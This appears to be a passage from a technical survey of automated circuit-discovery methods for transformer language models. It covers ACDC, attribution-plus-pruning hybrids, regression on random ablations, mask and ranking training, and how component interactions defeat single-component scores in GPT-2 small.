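The standard form of backward elimination tests every remaining component before each removal. For the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, continuing until nothing was left would require about 528 million tests. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a shortcut called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests each edge only once:

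1. Start with the full model as the current circuit, and sort its units from output to input.
2. Take the next unit and go through the edges that lead into it, one by one.
3. Patch an edge with its value from the counterfactual prompt, while keeping all earlier removals in place.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the intact model's output. If patching this edge increased the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
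5. Continue until no units are left.

ACDC works backwards from the output, which lets it remove whole branches. Once a unit has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can no longer affect the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too.

ACDC measures joint effects because it tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges it has removed. But it tests edges in whatever order it reaches them and removes each one that passes, rather than looking for the least harmful edge at each step.

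In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

### Threshold, order and metric

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions by naming the next argument. They compared the results with a circuit that other researchers had found by hand:

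| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one found by hand, but both favour a wrong argument name on average. The 258-edge circuit favours the right one and includes head L1H2, which the higher threshold removes. The earlier researchers had described this head as helpful but not essential. So the threshold that best reproduces a human explanation may be too high to preserve the behaviour.

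The threshold limits how much divergence each removal can add, but the total can be much larger. Going from 1,377 edges to 258 takes 1,119 removals, and if each added just under 0.005, the total divergence would be almost 5.6. The actual figure was 0.33, but ACDC's rule does not guarantee a total that low.

The order of testing matters most when components can replace each other. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an MLP that computes OR. ACDC tests one head's edge first and removes it, because the other head is enough to keep the output unchanged. It then has to keep the second head's edge, since removing both would change the output. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the first head instead. The circuit would work either way, but we can't infer from it which head matters more.

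Order also affected the results in a trained model. On induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, ACDC did better when it tested the heads in each layer from lowest to highest number. Conmy and colleagues used the opposite order in their other experiments. Head numbers are arbitrary, so a researcher could run ACDC in several orders and check which edges it keeps every time.

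The choice of metric can also make the search miss components. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, removing a component that works against the right answer counts as an improvement, so on IOI it missed the negative name movers. With KL divergence it recovered them, but only at very small thresholds.

Conmy and colleagues also tried matching the full model's logit difference instead of maximising the circuit's, and found this unstable. When the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, removing a useful component brings the two closer, so ACDC discards a component it would have kept at another point in the run. In an early run on IOI, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, while the target was about 3.55. KL divergence avoids this problem because its minimum is zero, which a circuit cannot overshoot. Conmy and colleagues recommend it as the least flawed metric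 they tried.

### Shortlist, then search

Several methods save time by discarding most components with quick attribution scores and then searching among the rest. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) report in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that running EAP and then ACDC gives better results.

The main decision is how much to discard. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses EAP with a very low cutoff, then applies edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which of the remaining edges to keep. It also starts this training from the EAP scores.

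In a test on IOI in GPT-2 small that removed about 94% of the edges, EAP alone took 4 seconds, edge pruning alone took 2,921 seconds, and combining the two took 1,579 seconds. The combined method's circuits reached an accuracy of 0.759, compared with 0.772 for edge pruning and 0.698 for EAP.

The circuits also differed in which heads they contained. EAP gives low scores to the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name in IOI, so it misses some of them when used alone to find a small circuit. A low cutoff kept them on the shortlist, and the pruning step then kept all four (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10). Gu and colleagues studied only this task and model and did not tune the cutoff, so it is unclear how long the shortlist needs to be for other tasks or models.

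Methods for compressing models can also produce a shortlist. Path patching, the manual technique used to find the original IOI circuit, measures how much one head affects the output through a particular later component. Researchers first find the heads that affect the logits, then look for earlier heads that affect those. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) remove some heads with a pruning algorithm before path patching. The algorithm gives a head a high score when it has large weights and its activations differ a lot between the clean and counterfactual prompts.

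This score can miss heads that are part of the circuit but behave almost identically on both prompts, such as a head that always attends to the previous token. Andersen and colleagues therefore also run an ordinary pruning algorithm, which does not use the contrast between the prompts, and keep every head that either method selects. When they tested the two pruning methods separately on GPT-2 small, each retained about 86% of the heads that path patching had found.

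With the combined shortlist, path patching had 56% fewer heads to search on average and ran 60% to 93% faster. Path patching still tests one sending head at a time, so this hybrid saves computation but doesn't search over joint effects.

### Balanced utility causal selection

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combine a shortlist with forward greedy search in a method called balanced utility causal selection (BUC). They wanted to know which attention heads make a model's answer depend on how many times a symbol appears. Each of their prompts to Pythia-410M contains either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or 150 Bs and 50 Cs, followed by 50 As. The model chooses between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. If y is the logit difference between the two words, the count effect Δ is the average y on prompts with 150 Bs minus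 the average y on those with 50 Bs.

BUC scores a set of heads H in two ways. The removal score, which Li and colleagues call shrink, measures how much of the count effect disappears when the outputs of all the heads in H are set to zero:

shrink(H) = 1 − |Δ_abl(H)| / |Δ|

where Δ_abl(H) is the count effect that remains.

The recovery score, called match, measures whether the same heads can carry the effect from one condition to the other. On prompts with 50 Bs, BUC replaces the outputs of the heads in H with their averages from prompts with 150 Bs, and records the rise in y as the gain Γ. It also does the reverse, and records the fall in y. The score in each direction is

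match(H) = 1 − |Δ − Γ(H)| / |Δ|

and BUC averages the two. Both interventions affect only the last position in the prompt.

The objective is a weighted average:

Q(H) = λ · shrink(H) + (1 − λ) · match(H)

with λ = 1/2 in the main experiments. Suppose that Δ is 2, and that 0.4 remains after ablation. Then shrink is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. If patching raises y by 1.5 in one direction, match is 0.75. If it lowers y by 2.6 in the other, match is 0.7, because an overshoot of 0.6 counts as an error. The average match is 0.725, and Q is about 0.76.

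Li and colleagues use both scores because each can mislead. Ablation might reduce the count effect just by disrupting the model, and patching might change the answer even though other heads would maintain the effect if the patched heads were removed. A high match also does not mean that the heads are sufficient by themselves, because the rest of the model runs normally during the test.

The search has three stages:

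1. Score all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to y changes between the two counts, and keep the 192 with the largest absolute values. This contribution is the dot product of the head's output with the vector that separates the two answer words.
2. Apply both interventions to each of the 192 heads separately, calculate Q, and keep the best 48.
3. Run forward greedy search on those 48, adding the head that gives the highest Q for the whole set each time, up to 12 heads.

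The last stage tests at most 510 sets, while the same search over all 384 heads would test 4,542. In their higher-precision runs, Li and colleagues take the first set in the sequence that has a shrink of at least 0.85 and a match of at least 0.70. If no set meets both thresholds, they take all 12 heads and record that the search failed.

Each stage can discard heads that should have reached the next one. Stage 1 scores heads by their direct contribution, which excludes their effects through later layers, so a head that only controls where a later head attends may score near zero. Keeping half of the heads reduces this risk. Stage 2 tests its candidates one at a time and keeps only a quarter of them, so it can discard a head that matters only in combination with another before BUC has measured any joint effects.

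### Sampling several circuits and keeping the best

A wrapper can also generate complete circuits with a method that takes less compute, then test each one. Wu and Barez do this to explain a model's answer to a single prompt. They argue that attribution scores from one prompt are noisy and don't capture how edges combine, so the top-ranked edges often make a poor circuit. They also noticed that scores from a paraphrase of the prompt sometimes gave a circuit that worked well on the original.

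Best-of-N sampling generates several paraphrases of the original prompt (nine in the main experiments), calculates EAP-IG scores separately for the original and each paraphrase, and builds a circuit of the required size from each set of scores. It then runs every circuit on the original prompt and keeps the one whose result is closest to the full model's. The measure of closeness is faithfulness, with equal penalties for falling short and overshooting, so faithfulness values of 0.8 and 1.2 both score 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.

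Wu and Barez tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, scored 0.6 on average. Circuits built using edge scores from the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same level. Averaging the edge scores over all ten versions did no better than using the original alone, possibly because averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording. The gain therefore came from testing complete circuits, although using the same prompt to pick the best of ten circuits and to compute the final score also favours lucky circuits.

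The ten circuits overlapped. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits from the prompt and its substitutes with a circuit for the whole task. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, and all except the one from the original prompt shared another 23.

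## How can a method learn from many sets at once?

A step-by-step search changes the set of components slightly at each step and uses each measurement only to choose the next change. Researchers can also run the model on many very different sets and combine the results. The simplest way is to ablate random sets and fit a regression to the results. Other methods use gradient descent to train a mask, and two methods from 2026 train a ranking of all the components.

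### Regression on random sets

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, proposed a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a single input, it has three steps:

1. Ablate a random set that contains a fixed share of the components, and record the output.
2. Repeat this with thousands of other random sets.
3. Fit a linear model, output ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is 1 in the runs that left component i intact and 0 in the runs that ablated it.

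The coefficient wᵢ estimates how much component i adds on average, over many combinations of missing components. For an image classifier with 82,944 components, Shah and colleagues ran 200,000 ablations, each on a new random 5% of the components. The fitted linear model's predictions for new random sets correlated more strongly with the true outputs than predictions from single ablations or gradients did, although the researchers acknowledge that real networks are not linear.

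The share of components ablated affects what the coefficients measure. Suppose a researcher ablates A and B independently, each with probability p. A's coefficient is p in the OR case, where A makes a difference only when B is ablated, and 1 − p in the AND case, where A makes a difference only when B is present.

| Share ablated | Coefficient of A in the OR case | Coefficient of A in the AND case |
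|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Noising a very low share of the components gives nearly the same result as noising one at a time, and noising a very high share gives nearly the same result as denoising one at a time. At 50%, the regression assigns credit to A and B in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases.

Game theory uses similar averages to measure how much each player contributes to a team. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that fitting the regression to all subsets with equal weight gives the Banzhaf value, a player's average contribution over all possible teams of the other players. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes a different weighting that gives the better-known Shapley values, which add up exactly to the effect of removing everything. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values by sampling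 and found that removing the 30 highest-scoring filters from an image classifier destroyed its accuracy.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to attention heads in ten models that answer questions about images. Each model had to name the main object in a photo. The researchers ablated a head by replacing the information it reads from the photo with an average over other photos. Ablating one head at a time revealed little. In one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

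For each photo, Kim and colleagues then ablated 10,000 random sets, each containing 75% of the heads. They fitted the regression to 80% of these runs and tested it on the rest, where it explained between 77% and 92% of the variation on average, depending on the model. Ranking heads by their coefficients took fewer heads to reach a faithfulness above 0.8 than ranking them by their single effects. Reaching a removal effect of 0.8 took many more heads than reaching that faithfulness, and the gap grew with model size. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant heads.

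They also varied the share of heads ablated from 12.5% to 87.5%. Shares above 50% led to smaller sets at the same faithfulness and at the same removal effect. They attribute this to the remaining heads being less able to compensate when many are ablated at once. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If any one of five heads is enough to preserve the behaviour, their importance shows only in runs where all five are ablated. Ablating 75% of the heads removes all five in about 24% of runs, but ablating 12.5% does so in about one run in 33,000, so 10,000 runs would probably include no such run.

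### Training a mask

Most random sets are poor candidates, and the regression spends as much computation on them as on good ones. Mask training concentrates on promising sets. Each component gets a mask value zᵢ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes a mixture:

zᵢ × (its own output) + (1 − zᵢ) × (its replacement value)

A mask value of 1 keeps a component, and a value of 0 ablates it. Because the values can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust them all together to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. Rounding the final values to 0 or 1 gives the set of components to keep. Each backward pass measures every component's slope with the others at their current mask values, so a component's slope can change when its backup is ablated.

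An early version of this idea is subnetwork probing, which *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced to test what a pretrained language model knows. It searches for a subset of the model's weights that can do a task when all the other weights are zero. Instead of training each mask value directly, it trains the distribution from which it draws that value, called the hard concrete distribution. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the full recipe. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, then compute

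s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θᵢ) / β)

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, θᵢ is the trainable parameter and β is a fixed temperature. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The cut-off means that many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 2/3 and θᵢ = 0, about 17% of draws are 0 and another 17% are 1. Raising θᵢ to 3 increases the share of 1s to about 80%. The probability that a mask value is not zero changes smoothly with θᵢ, so the penalty can use that probability in place of a count of the components kept.

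Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to circuits so they could compare it with ACDC. They trained the mask to keep the model's output close to its original output, and replaced removed components with their counterfactual outputs instead of the zeros used in the original method.

Masks can also look for components with a specific role. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, wanted to find the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable x during simple arithmetic. They trained a mask over 1,640 attention heads and MLP layers to meet two requirements:

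- Patching the chosen components from a prompt with a different x should change the answer to that prompt's answer.
- Patching them from a prompt that subtracts where the original adds, or the reverse, should leave the answer unchanged.

With only the first requirement, the mask selected ten MLP layers, mostly late in the model. Patching them produced the desired answer in 93% of the first kind of test but only 11% of the second. These layers probably carry the finished result, so patching them replaces the whole answer. With both requirements, the mask selected nine attention heads and one MLP layer, and patching these produced the desired answer in 84% of the first kind of test and 82% of the second. The same ten components also worked on multiplication problems, which were not in the training data.

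### Masks for edges

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives each edge its own mask value. A unit's output may then reach one later unit but not another, so the units no longer share a single residual stream. Edge Pruning therefore stores all earlier outputs separately and makes a new mix of them for each unit, which takes more memory.

Training minimises the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. Instead of a fixed penalty, Edge Pruning uses a target for the share of edges removed, and raises this target gradually from 0. If s is the current share and t is the target, the extra loss is

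λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

and training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ as well, to keep the pressure on while s is below t. The final share usually ends up slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a target above 1, even though removing more than 100% of the edges is impossible.

With masks on edges alone, training often stopped with too many edges left. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a mask value for each unit and multiplied it by the values of the edges leaving that unit. Setting a unit's value to 0 removes all of these edges. At the end, only edges with values above a threshold, such as 0.5, stay.

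Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, changed how training draws the mask values. Optimising the values directly can leave them stuck between 0 and 1, which is why earlier methods sample them. In Li and Janson's method, uniform gradient sampling, each edge has a parameter θ that estimates the probability that it belongs in the circuit. Let w = θ(1 − θ). On each run, the edge's mask value is

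- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

When θ = 0.5, the edge gets an intermediate value in 25% of runs. When θ = 0.9, this falls to 9%, and the edge is fully on in 85.5% of runs. Only the runs with intermediate values provide a slope for how the edge affects the loss. Averaging this slope over values spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives the full difference between removing the edge and keeping it, for the same reason that averaging along the path gave the right answer for min(a, 1). The update therefore estimates the edge's exact effect while the other edges are in a random, but increasingly plausible, combination of states.

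A method that trains a mask can train the replacement values alongside it. Li and Janson replace each missing component with the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. The best constants depend on which other components are missing, so ACDC would have to train new ones for every candidate circuit. On IOI, 1,000-edge circuits had a 32% lower loss with optimal ablation than with counterfactual replacement values.

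### A penalty against half-measures

Li and Janson avoid intermediate mask values by sampling. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead train the mask values directly and penalise intermediate ones. Their method, penalized gradient-based causal tracing (PGB-CT), searches for the set of at most S components with the largest joint effect when patched. Its mask reverses the convention used above, so mᵢ = 1 means that component i takes its counterfactual value and mᵢ = 0 means that it is left alone.

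If ℓ(m) is the effect of patching with mask m, PGB-CT minimises

1 / (1 + ℓ(m)) + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂ mᵀ(1 − m)

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and mᵀ(1 − m) is the sum of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) over all components.

The first term gets smaller as the effect ℓ grows, so minimising it maximises the effect. As ℓ rises from 0 to 1, 9 and 99, the term falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Yan and colleagues use this form because some effects have no upper limit. Their measure of gender bias, for example, is the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities, which becomes huge if the probability in the denominator is close to zero. Gradient descent on such a measure can take very large steps. Without penalties, the transformation would not change which set is best, because a larger ℓ always gives a smaller first term. With penalties, a set that already has a large effect gains little from further increases,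 so an extra component is less likely to lower the first term by more than the penalty it adds.

The λ₁ term penalises every component patched, but it doesn't prevent components from being half-patched. Suppose a behaviour needs both A and B, and its strength is max(a + b − 1, 0), where a and b are 1 when the components are intact and 0 when they are patched. Patching A fully reduces the strength to 0. Patching half of A and half of B does the same, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Both masks sum to 1, so the λ₁ term penalises them equally. But if we then keep only components with mask values above 0.5, the second mask selects nothing and the behaviour survives.

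The λ₂ term separates the two masks. The product mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) is 0 when mᵢ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at mᵢ = 0.5. Patching A completely adds nothing, while the half-and-half mask adds 0.5λ₂.

The slope of the combined penalty for one component is λ₁ + λ₂(1 − 2mᵢ). With λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 1, it takes these values:

| mᵢ | Slope of the penalty | Penalty pushes mᵢ towards |
|---|---|---|
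| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | neither |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 1 |

The turning point is at (1 + λ₁/λ₂)/2. If λ₁ is at least as large as λ₂, this is at least 1, so the penalty pushes every component towards 0 and only a component's effect on the behaviour can keep it in the set.

Yan and colleagues start with small penalties and increase them during training, so that mask values don't settle at 0 or 1 before the method has compared many combinations. After each pass through the data, they count the components with mask values above 0.5 and stop when there are at most S.

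PGB-CT at first selected almost nothing but neurons when choosing between attention heads and neurons, because GPT-2 medium has 24,576 MLP neurons and only 384 heads, and the neurons have a much stronger combined effect. Treating all the neurons in a layer as one component solved this. Yan and colleagues then applied PGB-CT to the variable-binding task in LLaMA-13B and selected eight heads and two MLP layers. Of these ten components, only five heads also appear in the set that Davies and colleagues had found for the same task and model.

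### Training a ranking

A trained mask gives a circuit of only one size, so finding circuits of ten sizes takes about ten training runs. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, a method that trains one score per component and gives circuits of every size from a single run. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

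Every training step uses a different circuit size:

1. Draw a size k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Give each component the mask value σ(sᵢ + c), where sᵢ is its score and c is a constant that makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with this mask, where 1 means keep and 0 means patch.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. When k = 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. When k = 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. As k increases, every value rises and the order stays the same. Since the values must add up to k, raising one component's score lowers the others' mask values, and this effect replaces the sparsity penalty.

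All scores start at zero, so every component has the same mask value at the first step, and a random k moves them all together between their counterfactual and clean outputs. This closely resembles integrated gradients, and Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a weighted version of integrated gradients, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. Later steps measure each component alongside those currently ranked highly.

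A single ranking can't always include the best set of every size. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, C was the best single component to keep, but A and B were the best pair. If C is ranked first, the top two can't be A and B, yet the order C, A, B has the highest total faithfulness if both sizes count equally.

### From large sets to small ones

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) also trains a ranking, but its method, JuntaLearner, runs the model on sets in which every component is either fully in or fully out. Each component has a trainable number θᵢ, called its inclusion logit. To draw a set of size k, JuntaLearner adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and keeps the k components with the highest totals. When k = 1, this makes the chance of drawing component i proportional to e^θᵢ. With logits of 2, 0 and 0, for example,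 the first component is drawn 79% of the time and the others about 11% each. JuntaLearner therefore draws components with high logits often but still tries the others sometimes.

JuntaLearner patches each set it draws, measures the noising effect, and adjusts the logits to make sets with large effects more likely. Choosing whether a unit is in or out of the set has no slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth approximation to the selection.

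The sets start large and shrink during training. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets are more likely to contain a component together with its backups. A random set of 20 heads includes any particular pair about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a set of 3. But it is hard to tell which members of a large set caused its effect, so the smaller sets separate the useful members from the rest. Training moves to the next size when the top of the ranking has stabilised or the current size's share of the steps runs out.

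The final logits poorly reflect the size of each component's effect. The training algorithm, Adam, scales each logit's updates by that logit's own recent gradients, so a component with a small but steady effect can end with a logit similar to that of a component with a large effect. JuntaLearner ranks components by the sum of their gradients throughout training. It first rescales each step's gradients and limits how much any one step can add, because a component can get a large gradient just by appearing in a good set.

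### Witnesses

JuntaLearner can optionally deal with backups outside the patched set by holding some downstream components, called witnesses, at their values from the original prompt. The term comes from philosophical work on causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw.

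The same reasoning applies to a model in which B switches on only when A is off. Suppose the output is a + b, with b = 1 − a. On the clean prompt, a is 1 and b is 0. Patching A to 0 raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1 and A appears unimportant. If B is held at its original value of 0, patching A lowers the output to 0, which reveals A's full effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the name movers in GPT-2's IOI circuit. As a group, the main name movers had a noising effect of 0.14, while their backups had 0.74. With witnesses, the main name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

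Witnesses don't help when two interchangeable components are both active from the start. With the metric min(a + b, 1) and both values at 1, holding B at 1 keeps the output at 1 after A is patched, so the two components have to be in the same patched set. Witnesses can also hide real effects. If A works by sending information to B, holding B at its original value blocks A's influence. JuntaLearner can therefore hold none, half or all of the downstream components, with the half picked at random each time. Holding all of them made the rankings worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and had mixed results on Qwen3-1.7B. The default settings for all three models use no witnesses.

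### What the training rewards

These methods also differ in which components they patch during training, and this affects which ones they find.

| Method | Patched during training | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Everything outside the set | Output close to the full model's |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Everything outside the set | Output close to the full model's |
| MAttr | Everything outside the set | A large logit difference |
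| PGB-CT | The set itself | A large change in the chosen metric |
| JuntaLearner | The set itself | A large loss of the behaviour |

Patching everything outside the set trains for sufficiency, because the chosen components must produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, while patching the set itself trains for necessity, because the rest of the model must fail without those components. The smallest sets for these two aims can differ, as the toy circuit with an AND and an OR showed, so even a perfect optimiser could return different components for each aim.

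Vaidyanathan and colleagues see the same pattern when they compare MAttr and JuntaLearner, with MAttr doing relatively better on faithfulness and JuntaLearner on the removal effect. JuntaLearner can also train on the noising and denoising effects together, but training on noising alone did at least as well in their experiments.

The choice of metric matters here, as it did for ACDC. Edge Pruning uses KL divergence, which doesn't reward a circuit for overshooting the full model. MAttr's reward, however, keeps growing with the logit difference, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr's circuits often overshot by a wide margin.

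### Rounding, tuning and local optima

Rounding can change a set's effect whenever training relied on intermediate values. Davies and colleagues found that it usually made little difference, which they attribute to their sparsity penalty. MAttr doesn't round during training, but its final circuits use the top k components fully and patch the others fully. In the three-component example with k = 1, training would have run the model with 71% of the first component and 25% of the second, which may behave differently from the first component alone. The difference shrinks as the scores move further apart. JuntaLearner avoids the problem by only running the model with each component either fully used or fully patched, but its gradients are approximate as a result.

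Most of these methods also need tuning. The strength of a sparsity penalty controls the set's size only indirectly, so researchers have to try several values. Arora and colleagues removed that penalty, and for whole heads and MLP layers they had to tune only the learning rate. For smaller units such as neurons, they also had to change a setting in Adam. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 572 training runs to explore JuntaLearner's settings, although 150 of these repeated a configuration with a different random seed.

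Finally, gradient descent can settle on a set that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that PGB-CT isn't guaranteed to find the best set. With the metric min(a + b, 1), the result can depend on the starting point. If training starts with A and B both intact, patching a little of either changes nothing, so both slopes are zero and the penalty keeps both out of the set. If it starts with both fully patched, restoring a little of either brings back some of the behaviour, so the slopes favour keeping both in the set.

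## What do single-component scores miss?

Exact patching removes the estimation error from a component's score, but the score still describes the component in only one setting, with the rest of the model running normally. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the result changes in a different setting. They used exact patching on every attention head in GPT-2 small, with 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in which the counterfactual prompts had three unrelated names.

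### One head in two settings

Patching a head changes that head's output, while the residual stream and the other heads in its layer carry everything else around it. Let a and a′ be the head's output on the clean and the counterfactual prompt, and let r and r′ be everything that goes around it on each prompt. Later layers work on the sum of the two, so we can combine them in four ways and measure the logit difference m each time. The head's two effects are

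noising effect = m(a, r) − m(a′, r)

denoising effect = m(a, r′) − m(a′, r′)

Both compare a with a′, but noising makes the comparison in clean surroundings and denoising makes it in counterfactual ones. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

where the interaction is m(a, r) − m(a′, r) − m(a, r′) + m(a′, r′). It is zero when the head adds the same amount in both settings.

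In the AND case, A has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, so its interaction with the rest of the model is +1. In the OR case it is −1. (These signs are the reverse of those for removing A and B together, because this interaction compares restoring the head and its surroundings together with restoring each separately.)

These are the results for seven heads in the IOI circuit:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
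|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

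L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but removing it from the intact model costs only 0.294.

### Which heads each ranking misses

Ranking heads by noising effect lowers the rank of those that copy the answer. The name mover L9H6 drops to 142nd place because removing it raises the logit difference by 0.473. Ranking by absolute value would put it ninth, but among heads that work against the right answer. The four backups that behave most like name movers fall from places 4–12 to places 15–128. The top 26 heads by signed noising effect would still include three of those four backups, but not L9H6 or L9H0.

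Ranking by denoising effect misses heads that act earlier. The circuit has nine heads that detect the repeated name or help others to detect it. All nine are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by denoising effect. L8H6, which uses their signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, ranks 1st by noising effect and 133rd by denoising effect. The counterfactual prompt has three unrelated names, so "Mary" isn't there to copy, and restoring a signal to avoid "John" cannot bring back the right answer by itself.

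Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit, even though both use exact measurements. Averaging also hides how much the effects vary across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Interactions inside a set

A second identity covers sets. For two components,

f({A, B}) = f({A}) + f({B}) + I({A, B})

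where I({A, B}) is their interaction. For a larger set T, define I(T) as whatever remains of f(T) after subtracting the individual effects of its members and the interactions of all its smaller subsets. For any set S, it follows that

f(S) = Σ f({i}) + Σ I(T)

where the first sum covers every component i in S and the second covers every subset T of S with at least two members. This is true of any model, because the definition puts everything the individual effects leave out into the interactions. What matters is how large they are. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets of two or more heads, and an individual ranking measures none of their interactions.

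Suppose a behaviour survives as long as any two of A, B and C are present. Removing one component has no effect, so all three noising effects are 0. Restoring one component to a model that lacks all three also has no effect, so all three denoising effects are 0. Ranking components by either effect would therefore place A, B and C level with components that do nothing. But removing any pair destroys the behaviour, so each pair has an interaction of 1. Removing all three also has a total effect of 1, so the three-way interaction is 1 − 3 = −2.

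Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in GPT-2 small's MLP layers when the model completes a range of years. Removing MLP 1 lowered their metric by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The two layers do partly the same job, so each matters more when the other is missing.

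Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller than the individual scores suggest. In IOI, every one of the 36 pairs made up of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine repetition-detecting heads has a negative interaction. The S-inhibition heads rely on information from those earlier heads, so adding the two individual scores partly counts the same loss twice. Patching all 144 heads in the model also did less damage than patching only the circuit's 26. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it.

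A head's total interaction with the rest of the model does not show which other heads it interacts with. The backup head L11H2 has an interaction of 0.596 with the three name movers. Removing it raises the logit difference by 0.36 when they are present and lowers it by 0.24 when they are gone. Yet its total interaction is only 0.002, which alone would suggest that its effect hardly depends on the rest of the model.

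### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name to the output. The researchers suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

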